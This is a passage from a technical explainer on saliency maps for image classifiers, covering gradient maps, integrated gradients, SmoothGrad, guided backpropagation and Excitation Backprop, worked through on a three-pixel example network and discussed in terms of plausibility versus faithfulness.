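# Saliency maps as visual explanations of image classifiers: how they are computed and how they are judged

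## What a saliency map shows and what "better" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "boat" or "hummingbird". A convolutional neural network, a standard design, computes these scores using millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network labeled a particular photograph a boat. A saliency map is an array of values, one per pixel or region of the image, meant to show how much each part mattered to the score of a chosen class. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the photograph. A saliency method is the procedure that produces the map from a trained network, an image and a class. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods.

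In vision research, an older kind of saliency map predicts which parts of a picture will draw people's eyes, without involving a classifier. Researchers check these maps against eye-tracker recordings, so human behaviour is the right answer by definition. A map of a classifier's evidence must instead match what happened inside that particular network. Some of the difficulty in judging such maps comes from testing them as if they were the older kind.

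### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A function called ReLU usually follows, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The next layer's filters run over all of these feature maps at once, so they can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Some layers also shrink the grid. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier of everyday photographs whose deepest feature maps measure only 7 by 7 cells.

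After the convolutional layers come fully connected ones, where each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. The last layer has one output per class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on saliency maps, used a network with five convolutional layers, 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others. It ended in 1,000 outputs, one for each class in its training set of 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. Such an output is the class score $S_c$, also known as the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

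$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The choice between a class's score and its probability matters because the probability of "boat" can rise merely because the score of "aeroplane" fell. Simonyan and colleagues used the score.

A network small enough to compute by hand makes it easier to compare methods. It has three pixels, $x = (2, 1, 1)$, two hidden units and a single score, for "cat":

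$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - x_3) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4 + 1 - 1) = 4$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2x_3) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 2) = 3$$

$$S = h_1 - h_2 = 4 - 3 = 1$$

The first hidden unit raises the "cat" score and the second lowers it. Suppose a person has drawn a box around the cat, and the box covers pixels 1 and 2. Such a box or outline is called an annotation. Pixel 3 is context, the part of the image outside the object. Pixel 2 is a difficult case because it lies on the cat and feeds both hidden units, so it raises the score through one and lowers it through the other.

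Many saliency methods start from the gradient of a class score, which measures how fast the score changes when one pixel's value changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the list of weights, the same for every image. A deep network is not linear, so a gradient computed at one image describes the score's behavior only for images very close to it.

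Backpropagation computes the whole gradient, one slope per input, in a single pass. Estimating it by nudging each input in turn would mean running the network again for every input, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Backpropagation starts at the chosen score and works down through the layers, multiplying slopes using the chain rule. If the score rises by 3 for each unit of increase in some hidden value, and that hidden value rises by 2 for each unit of increase in a pixel, then the pixel's slope along that route is 6. Adding the slopes along all routes gives the pixel's total slope. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, whereas a saliency method leaves the weights unchanged and continues the pass down to the image. The term "backpropagation" also covers passes that send down some signal other than a slope, and several saliency methods differ mainly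 in what that signal is and what happens to it at each unit.

### Grounding a prediction in pixels

Grounding a prediction means assigning it to the places in the image that served as evidence for it. Bargal and Zunino use the word this way in a survey of their own work, and they ground one class output at a time. In one of their examples, a video shows both cliff diving and horse riding, and their map for "cliff diving" highlights only the evidence for that activity. The map for "horse riding" on the same frames should be different.

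The question also concerns one image at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) note in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that the wheelhouse may be the best evidence for "ship" in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another. When they averaged the maps over many ships, the most salient region was the centre of the picture, so the average gave very little information about ships.

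Even for a fixed image and class, more than one saliency map can be justified. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and a furry ear might answer the first but not the second. Each question can also have many mathematically valid answers. If the shares assigned to the small network's three pixels must add up to the score of 1, then (1, 0, 0) works, as do (2, 1, −2) and infinitely many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that, in general, there is one prediction but as many unknowns as input features. A method therefore has to add its own assumptions to produce a single answer.

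Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this is true of every method and that the assumptions have visible effects. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. When methods disagree this much, a user needs a way to judge which map is better and what it is better at.

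### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in explanations of language models, and the distinction applies directly to images too. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a saliency map means how closely the map matches what people consider good evidence. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, requiring the map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

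The two standards give different results in a case from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). The paper compares a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses statistics of small image patches into one long vector and scores it with a linear model. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes and annotated boxes. On "boat", the network reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks pictures with boats above pictures without) of 77.20%, and the Fisher vector classifier reached 70.88%. On "sheep", the gap was far wider, 74.04% against 49.58%. The similar boat scores alone don't show whether both classifiers had learned what a boat looks like.

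Bach and colleagues then traced the "boat" score back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method in which each unit divides the value it receives among its inputs according to their contributions. Most of the relevance fell on the boat for the network and on the water below it for the Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who studied the same two classifiers, show sea pictures in which sailing boats in front of the horizon get negative values, meaning that they count as evidence against "boat", because they hide part of the scene that the Fisher vector classifier relies on.

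For the Fisher vector classifier, the faithful map marks the water and the plausible map marks the boat. Most viewers would probably prefer the plausible map. It would also score a hit in the widely used pointing game, because its highest value would fall inside the annotated box. But the map would be wrong about this classifier and roughly right about the convolutional network. The box is the same for both classifiers, so a test that only compares the map with the box would give the same result for both.

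An obvious worry about this example is that the evidence for the water itself comes from a saliency map. Lapuschkin and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't, because the Fisher vector classifier answered "aeroplane" when shown a shipwreck on land. That is only one picture, and suggestive at most. Their "horse" case is clearer. The map pointed to a copyright tag, which appears in about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures. In an experiment that doesn't require a map, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it detected one.

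Bach and colleagues also used the annotated boxes to measure how much a classifier relies on context. For each class, they divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, and interpreted a high ratio as heavy use of context. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was particularly high for "boat" and "aeroplane", which fits a reliance on water and sky. This measure doesn't assume that the evidence should lie inside the box, but it is valid only if the map is faithful to the classifier, which the boxes can't show.

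Neural networks do the same thing, so the problem isn't limited to outdated classifiers. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for cues that often appear with a class but aren't part of it, and found 322 across 233 classes. They then collected real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of a bird feeder without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". The feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the training pictures for that class.

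*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) estimates how common such cues are. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the five internal features of a trained network that best predict the class and asked crowd workers whether each feature belongs to the object. The workers judged that at least one of the five did not belong to the object in 357 classes, and that none of them did in 15 classes. Overall, they placed 4,370 of the 5,000 features on the object. I think this total matters as much for judging saliency maps as the 357 classes do, because a method that always marked the object, whatever the network had done, would look right most of the time.

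The same problem is harder to spot by eye in medical images. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how strongly their maps concentrate on tumours in brain scans, relative to a map spread evenly over the image. The median was 4.20 times for meningiomas and 1.73 times for gliomas, although the two tumour types occupy a similar share of the image. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, so the classifier may be using swelling outside the annotated outline. A faithful map would then score poorly. This is a conjecture, and the localisation figures are equally consistent with the maps simply being worse on gliomas.

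Jacovi and Goldberg respond to such problems by arguing that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-made labels. They reason that people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testers therefore have no correct answers to compare an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model is completely faithful, and ask for measures of how faithful a method is, so that it can count as faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

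Nine cases follow. The first is the gradient map, together with its sharper variant, guided backpropagation. The next four are Excitation Backprop, the pointing game, Grad-CAM, and a way of training classifiers so that their saliency peaks fall on the object. The last four are tests: scrambling the network's weights, removing the highlighted pixels, planting a known cue, and giving the maps to people doing a task.

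## The gradient of the class score, and the sharper maps of guided backpropagation

Simonyan and colleagues began with the linear case, in which the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. For a deep network, the first-order Taylor expansion, the standard way of replacing a curved function with a straight one near a point, supplies such weights around one particular image $I_0$:

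$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

These weights are the gradient of the class score at $I_0$. A colour image has three slopes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ its colour.

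A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The researchers expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is reasonable, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, and the three-pixel network from the previous section is a counterexample. Raising pixel 1 by one unit raises $h_1$ by 2 and leaves $h_2$ unchanged, so the score rises by 2. Raising pixel 2 raises both hidden units by 1, and the effects on the score cancel. Raising pixel 3 lowers $h_1$ by 1 and raises $h_2$ by 2, and both changes lower the score. The gradient is therefore $(2, 0, -3)$ and the map is $(2, 0, 3)$. The map peaks at pixel 3, which lies outside the box around the cat, and a reader who takes the heatmap as evidence for "cat" would misread this pixel, because it counts against that class.

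Keeping the signs would fix this example, but signs are hard to interpret in photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

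Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score to the probability because of their results with another technique, which generates an image that scores as high as possible for one class. Maximising the probability instead produced worse images. They also used the score for saliency maps, without giving a separate reason. The end of this section covers a serious objection later raised against that choice.

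The researchers tested the maps numerically on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), in which entrants had to name the object and draw a box around it, with five guesses per image. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the saliency map as a sample of the object's colours, and the pixels below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background's. From these samples they built two colour models, which GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, used to divide the whole image into object and background. They then drew the box around the largest connected piece of object. They added the colour step because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a head.

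The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for the group's own entry from the year before, both of which trained on annotated boxes. The result is impressive for a network that learned only from image labels. Some of the errors came from the classifier rather than the map, since the network's five guesses left out the correct class for 17.7% of validation images. But GraphCut drew the outlines, and the map's top 5% of pixels only had to fall mostly on the object. Because the contest scored agreement with human boxes, its results also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

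### From slopes to shares of the score

The slope at a pixel is different from the pixel's contribution to the score. In a linear model, the contribution is the weight times the pixel's value, so a large weight on a pixel with value zero adds nothing. Gradient times input applies the same multiplication to a deep network. For the three-pixel network it gives $(2 \cdot 2,\ 0 \cdot 1,\ -3 \cdot 1) = (4, 0, -3)$. The peak moves to pixel 1, on the cat, and the values add up to the score of 1. They add up exactly because this network has only ReLUs and no constant terms, but most real networks have constant terms. Gradient times input is also closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the boat and horse examples. Wang and colleagues note that one common version of that method equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, ignoring a small term added for numerical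 stability.

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes how the map looks in ways that can mislead. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph will appear in the product even when the gradient has no edge there. Black pixels usually have the value zero, which makes the product zero too, so if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will leave out the ball.

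Both the gradient and the product also fail when a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods assign zero importance to the only input, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. In a photograph, it would affect a feature so strong that making it slightly stronger or weaker no longer changes the score.

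Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a path instead of taking them at one point. The path begins at a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and fades in a straight line into the photograph $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the pixel's average slope along the path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives the correct credit of 1. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to come within 5% of the integral.

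The values always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness. For the three-pixel network with a black baseline, both hidden units are active along the whole path, so the slopes never change and integrated gradients also gives $(4, 0, -3)$.

Completeness alone leaves infinitely many possible maps, so Sundararajan and colleagues also required, for example, that two networks that compute the same function get the same map and that two inputs that play identical roles get equal credit. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets these requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims were later found, and supply corrected sets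 of axioms.

Some choices remain matters of taste even after the mathematics is repaired. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Another method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline is also a matter of taste. An image of random noise contains no object, so it could serve as a baseline just as a black image does. With a black baseline, the black ball disappears from the map again, because its pixels don't change between the baseline and the image.

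Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of failed to distinguish a flaw in the network from a flaw in the saliency method. One test they mention measures the share of a map that falls inside an annotated box. Their counterexample is a cabbage butterfly whose map also marks the leaf it sits on, since the leaf may well be part of the network's evidence.

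### Noise

People who look at a raw gradient map usually first notice speckle, with bright pixels scattered over the picture and roughly concentrated on the object. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network might depend on scattered pixels, but they suspected that the speckle appears because the slopes change erratically with tiny changes to the image. To check, they gradually moved one image toward a copy with faint random noise. The two looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel varied widely.

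Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and more than 50 samples brought little further improvement. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They counted a map as coherent if it highlighted only the object. This criterion measures plausibility, so the comparison can't show that the smoothed maps are more faithful. Caution is also warranted because the average of the gradients over noisy copies is the gradient of a blurred version of the score, which the network doesn't use to classify the photograph. The blurred version may still be more useful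 to someone who wants to know how the network behaves on images much like this one.

SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces this noise to samples that fall outside the valid range of pixel values, such as pixels brighter than white, and reports that its proportion can be as high as 12.62%.

Recent work still describes gradient maps as noisy or unstable. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls them "often dominated by noise" and applies SmoothGrad with nearly the original settings, 5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the gradient map first, then Grad-CAM, a later method that works on feature maps, because the raw maps tend to be noisy. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) attributes unstable maps to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients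 in deep networks to vary almost like random noise from one input to the next.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, also objects that gradients can highlight features that change the score quickly but mean nothing to a person. This may be desirable in a map meant to be faithful to the classifier, because if the score depends on a meaningless texture, the map should mark it.

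Gradient maps remain in use because they are fast to compute. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) considers them useful for quick inspection and debugging, since anyone with access to the network's weights can produce them with a few backward passes. There is less evidence about the newest network designs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies whether changes in training make gradient maps more stable, but only on convolutional networks and mid-sized datasets. It leaves transformers, the design behind many current vision systems, to future work.

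### Three ways back through a ReLU

Another way to get a cleaner picture is to change the backward pass. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which patterns in an image excite a given feature map. Simonyan and colleagues found that it differs from backpropagation only in how it handles ReLUs. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues then combined the two ReLU rules in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and named the result guided backpropagation.

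Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up, and $R$ the signal that arrives at it from above on the way down. The ReLU then passes on $R$ or zero, depending on the method:

| Method | The ReLU passes $R$ down if | "Cat" map for the three-pixel network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $y > 0$ | $(2, 0, -3)$ |
| DeconvNet | $R > 0$ | $(2, 1, -1)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $y > 0$ and $R > 0$ | $(2, 1, -1)$ |

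In the three-pixel network, the signal arriving at $h_1$ is $+1$ and the signal at $h_2$ is $-1$, because $h_2$ lowers the score. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal, leaving only the weights into $h_1$, which are 2, 1 and −1. The peak now falls on pixel 1, inside the box, and pixel 2 gets a positive value even though a small change to it does not affect the score.

DeconvNet gives the same map here only because both hidden units are active. A third unit, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1)$, that raises the score when active would be off for this image, since $1 - 2$ is negative. The gradient and guided backpropagation would send no signal back through it, but DeconvNet would, and its map would become $(1, 1, 0)$.

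The cleaner map omits all the evidence against "cat", a drawback that Wang and colleagues also note. If $h_2$ counts five times as heavily in the original network, so that $S = h_1 - 5h_2$, the score falls from 1 to −11, a firm rejection of "cat". The gradient changes to $(2, -4, -11)$, but the map from guided backpropagation is still $(2, 1, -1)$.

Guided backpropagation draws crisp outlines of eyes, fur and edges in photographs. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, though it tended to fail on plain backgrounds. They also found it the weakest at distinguishing two objects in the same picture, and left the reason for this as an open question.

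### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, propose an answer: guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image. They write all three rules as one formula, where $T$ is the signal that leaves the ReLU on the way down:

$$T = h(R)\,\frac{\partial g(y)}{\partial y}$$

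Each of the functions $h$ and $g$ is either a ReLU or returns its input unchanged. For the gradient, only $g$ is a ReLU; for DeconvNet, only $h$ is; and for guided backpropagation, both are.

They then analyse a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything about cats. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Consider a single patch of the image, $y$, and a filter $w$ that looks at it. Guided backpropagation adds a copy of the filter to the map at that place if two conditions hold: the filter responded to the patch, so $w^T y > 0$, and the weight $V$ that connects the response to the class score is positive. The copy is scaled by $V$. With many filters, the total approaches $N$ times the product of two averages:

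$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V, 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}(w^T y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to a patch have a positive component along it, so the second average points in the direction of the patch. The first average is a positive number that is the same for every class. Each patch therefore contributes a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image, whichever class the user chose.

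The other two methods each lack one of the conditions. The plain gradient keeps negative values of $V$, which cancel the positive ones on average, so the map is random noise, as it should be for an untrained network. DeconvNet keeps filters that didn't respond to the patch, so the filters cancel out and again leave only noise.

DeconvNet does draw recognisable pictures on real networks, and Nie and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, a layer that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the signal is passed back towards the image, it returns only to the position that held the largest value. This position nearly always had a positive response, so pooling restores the missing condition and DeconvNet starts to copy the image too. The match is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in its maps. Springenberg and colleagues had already seen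 this dependence in a comparison where DeconvNet failed completely without the recorded positions of the maxima, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without them.

The theorem requires independent Gaussian weights with mean zero in both layers, many filters, and patches of about equal overall brightness, and it ignores the borders of the image. The number of filters it needs is realistic because it depends on filter size, not image size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error in the averages below 0.1. A fully connected network, where every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, would need far more units. In the experiments, 70,000 such units recovered a small image less well than 64 convolutional filters did. Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper random networks by treating quantities that are only approximately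 independent as fully independent.

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an argument and observations, but no theorem. Training breaks the assumption of random weights, because the filters come to respond to particular patterns, such as edges. Patches without those patterns drop out of the picture, which they call partial image recovery. To explain why the class still makes no difference, they compare the weights into two randomly picked units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer ImageNet classifier. Because the two sets of weights have nearly the same distribution, they infer that all units in the layer send down almost the same picture. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, since similar distributions don't strictly imply similar pictures.

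On a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet each produce almost the same map of a photograph of a tabby cat for the top class as for randomly chosen ones. The researchers also compared the maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other methods. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal and the other two hardly changed. ResNet-50, a deeper network with a different design, behaved much like VGG-16.

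These results count heavily against using guided backpropagation to locate the evidence for a class, but they don't show that the gradient map is right. Gradient maps also changed greatly between classes on a VGG-16 with random weights, which has no class evidence to find, so a large change can be just a change in noise. Nie and colleagues overstate their case a little when they call the guided maps unrelated to the network's decisions, since the trained filters do determine which patches survive. A guided map gives some information about which patterns the convolutional layers respond to, but almost none about which of those patterns count as evidence for "tabby". The method also does badly in later tests that scramble a network's weights.

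### Changing the map without changing the predictions

The plain gradient has a problem of its own, which comes from using scores instead of probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every class score:

$$\tilde{S}_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

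Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every image, but each score's gradient changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Suppose the three-pixel network has a second output for "dog", and someone adds $3x_3$ to both scores. The gradient for "cat" changes from $(2, 0, -3)$ to $(2, 0, 0)$, so the context pixel disappears from the map even though the network's predictions are unchanged.

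Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16. They summed the responses in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. They made their maps with Grad-CAM, which also relies on gradients of the class score. For the altered network, the map meant to locate a soccer ball highlighted the upper left corner, and so did the map for "maze" on the same picture. Maps computed from probabilities didn't change.

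This could happen without sabotage, because ordinary training doesn't rule it out. Training adjusts weights to improve the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those unchanged, so training doesn't directly correct such a shift. Lerma and Lucas point out in an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), that two training runs could in principle produce networks with identical outputs and very different score gradients. Neither paper shows this happening by accident in a real network.

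Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients so often highlight the object if they could be anything. They hypothesize that a classifier also contains, as a by-product, a rough model of what images of each class look like. The quantity $e^{S_c(x)}$ can be read as proportional to how likely the image $x$ is among images of class $c$. The score's gradient then points in the direction that would make the image more typical of that class. If this model happens to resemble real images, the gradient will have sensible structure, whatever evidence the network uses to tell one class from another.

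They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an 18-layer network with 78.01% accuracy. They also trained three variants, which lost between 1.4 and 5.8 points of accuracy. One had an extra training term that brought the hidden model closer to real images, another had a term that pushed it away, and the third had a penalty on large gradients, which also improved the hidden model. The researchers then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The maps from the two variants with better hidden models did best, and those from the variant with the worse one did worst, as the hypothesis predicts.

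A second experiment used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the standard network. The maps from the two improved variants did better than the standard network's own gradient. This makes it harder to treat such a test as a measure of faithfulness, because a map computed from one network is not based on what another network did. Perhaps the standard network's gradient is too noisy to show clearly which pixels that network used, or perhaps the test rewards knowing where objects usually are.

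Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on score gradients. Using gradients of the probabilities instead stops this particular manipulation but brings back saturation. When the network is nearly certain, the probability barely moves, so its gradient is close to zero and leftover noise can dominate. The appendix to their paper shows that gradients taken after the softmax can be manipulated too. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to it barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. A third option is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. The shift common to both scores cancels without any softmax, and the map is relevant to a narrower question, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

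There is also some evidence in favour of scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares methods on networks with a planted trigger. Both gradient methods and integrated gradients located the target better with scores than with probabilities. No one had deliberately added a shift to these networks' scores, so the result doesn't answer the objection in principle, but it suggests that the shift may do little harm in ordinary use. Practice has changed little. *Introduction to Computer Vision* and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a paper on a newer attribution method, still define the gradient map by the class score.

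## Excitation Backprop: passing a class signal down through positive connections

Excitation Backprop passes shares of a fixed total down the network instead of slopes. The output unit for the chosen class starts with a probability of 1, and each unit divides what it receives among the units below that helped to activate it. The amount that reaches a location is its saliency. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Besides explaining a classifier's decisions, they said they wanted maps selective enough to locate one object in a crowded picture, so most of their experiments compare the maps with human annotations.

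### From one winner to a probability of winning

The idea comes from the Selective Tuning model, a theory of how human vision directs attention to whatever a task requires. The model is a pyramid of layers. Signals travel up from the picture, and then a selection process runs back down from one chosen unit at the top. In each layer, this process keeps the most relevant units and suppresses the rest, so the resulting map has just two values.

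Zhang and colleagues made the competition random. Imagine a walk that begins at the output unit for "cat", steps to one of the units that feed it, and continues down to the bottom, with stronger contributors more likely to be the next step. A unit's saliency is the probability that the walk passes through it. No program has to simulate such walks, because the probabilities follow from a sum over the layer above:

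$$P(a_j) = \sum_{a_i \in \mathcal{P}_j} P(a_j \mid a_i)\,P(a_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is a unit and $\mathcal{P}_j$ is the set of units that it feeds.

The probability of each step depends on two assumptions. One is that a unit's response is never negative, which ReLU guarantees. The other is that a unit detects some visual feature, such as an edge or a body part, and responds more strongly the surer the detection is. A unit's response multiplied by the weight of its connection then measures how much it helped to activate the unit above:

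$$P(a_j \mid a_i) = Z_i\,\hat{a}_j\,\max(w_{ji},\, 0)$$

where $\hat{a}_j$ is the response of the lower unit and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to the upper one. A connection with a negative weight can only lower the response of the unit above, so it gets no share.

The factor $Z_i$ is one divided by the sum of the positive contributions to unit $a_i$, so the shares add up to 1. Each unit therefore passes down all it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The exception is a unit with no positive input, which can still be active because of its constant term. Zhang and colleagues set $Z_i$ to zero in that case, so its share is not passed down.

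In the three-pixel network, the "cat" score has a positive connection only to $h_1$, so $h_1$ receives the whole signal. Pixel 1 contributed $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ to $h_1$ and pixel 2 contributed $1 \cdot 1 = 1$, while pixel 3 gets nothing because its weight is negative. The map is therefore $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, with its peak on the cat. Pixel 2 gets a fifth of the signal even though it lowers the score through $h_2$ as much as it raises it through $h_1$.

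For a convolutional layer, a program sets the negative weights to zero, which gives $W^+$, and then performs four operations on the whole layer at once. Here $A$ stands for the responses of the lower layer, and $\odot$ and $\oslash$ stand for entry-by-entry multiplication and division. The last column shows the step from the hidden units to the pixels.

| Operation | Result | Three-pixel network |
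|---|---|---|
| $X = (W^+)^T A$ | total positive input to each upper unit | $(5, 3)$ |
| $Y = P_{\text{above}} \oslash X$ | signal per unit of that input | $(0.2, 0)$ |
| $V = W^+ Y$ | signal sent back along the positive weights | $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ |
| $P_{\text{below}} = A \odot V$ | probability for each lower unit | $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ |

Deep-learning software already implements the two matrix products, because it uses them to run a layer forward and backward. The signal passes through ReLU and max-pooling layers as in ordinary backpropagation, because each unit there has only one possible winner below it.

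The pass usually stops before it reaches the pixels. Many networks receive photographs with the average colour subtracted, which makes dark pixels negative and violates the assumption that responses are non-negative. (The calculation above treats its three pixels as non-negative responses.) Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate layer, add up the probabilities of all its feature maps at each location, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Units in higher layers respond to larger areas, so their maps are coarser and pick out small details less precisely. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for each network by trying several on a separate set of images, and used the fourth pooling layer for VGG-16.

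### Subtracting the map for "not elephant"

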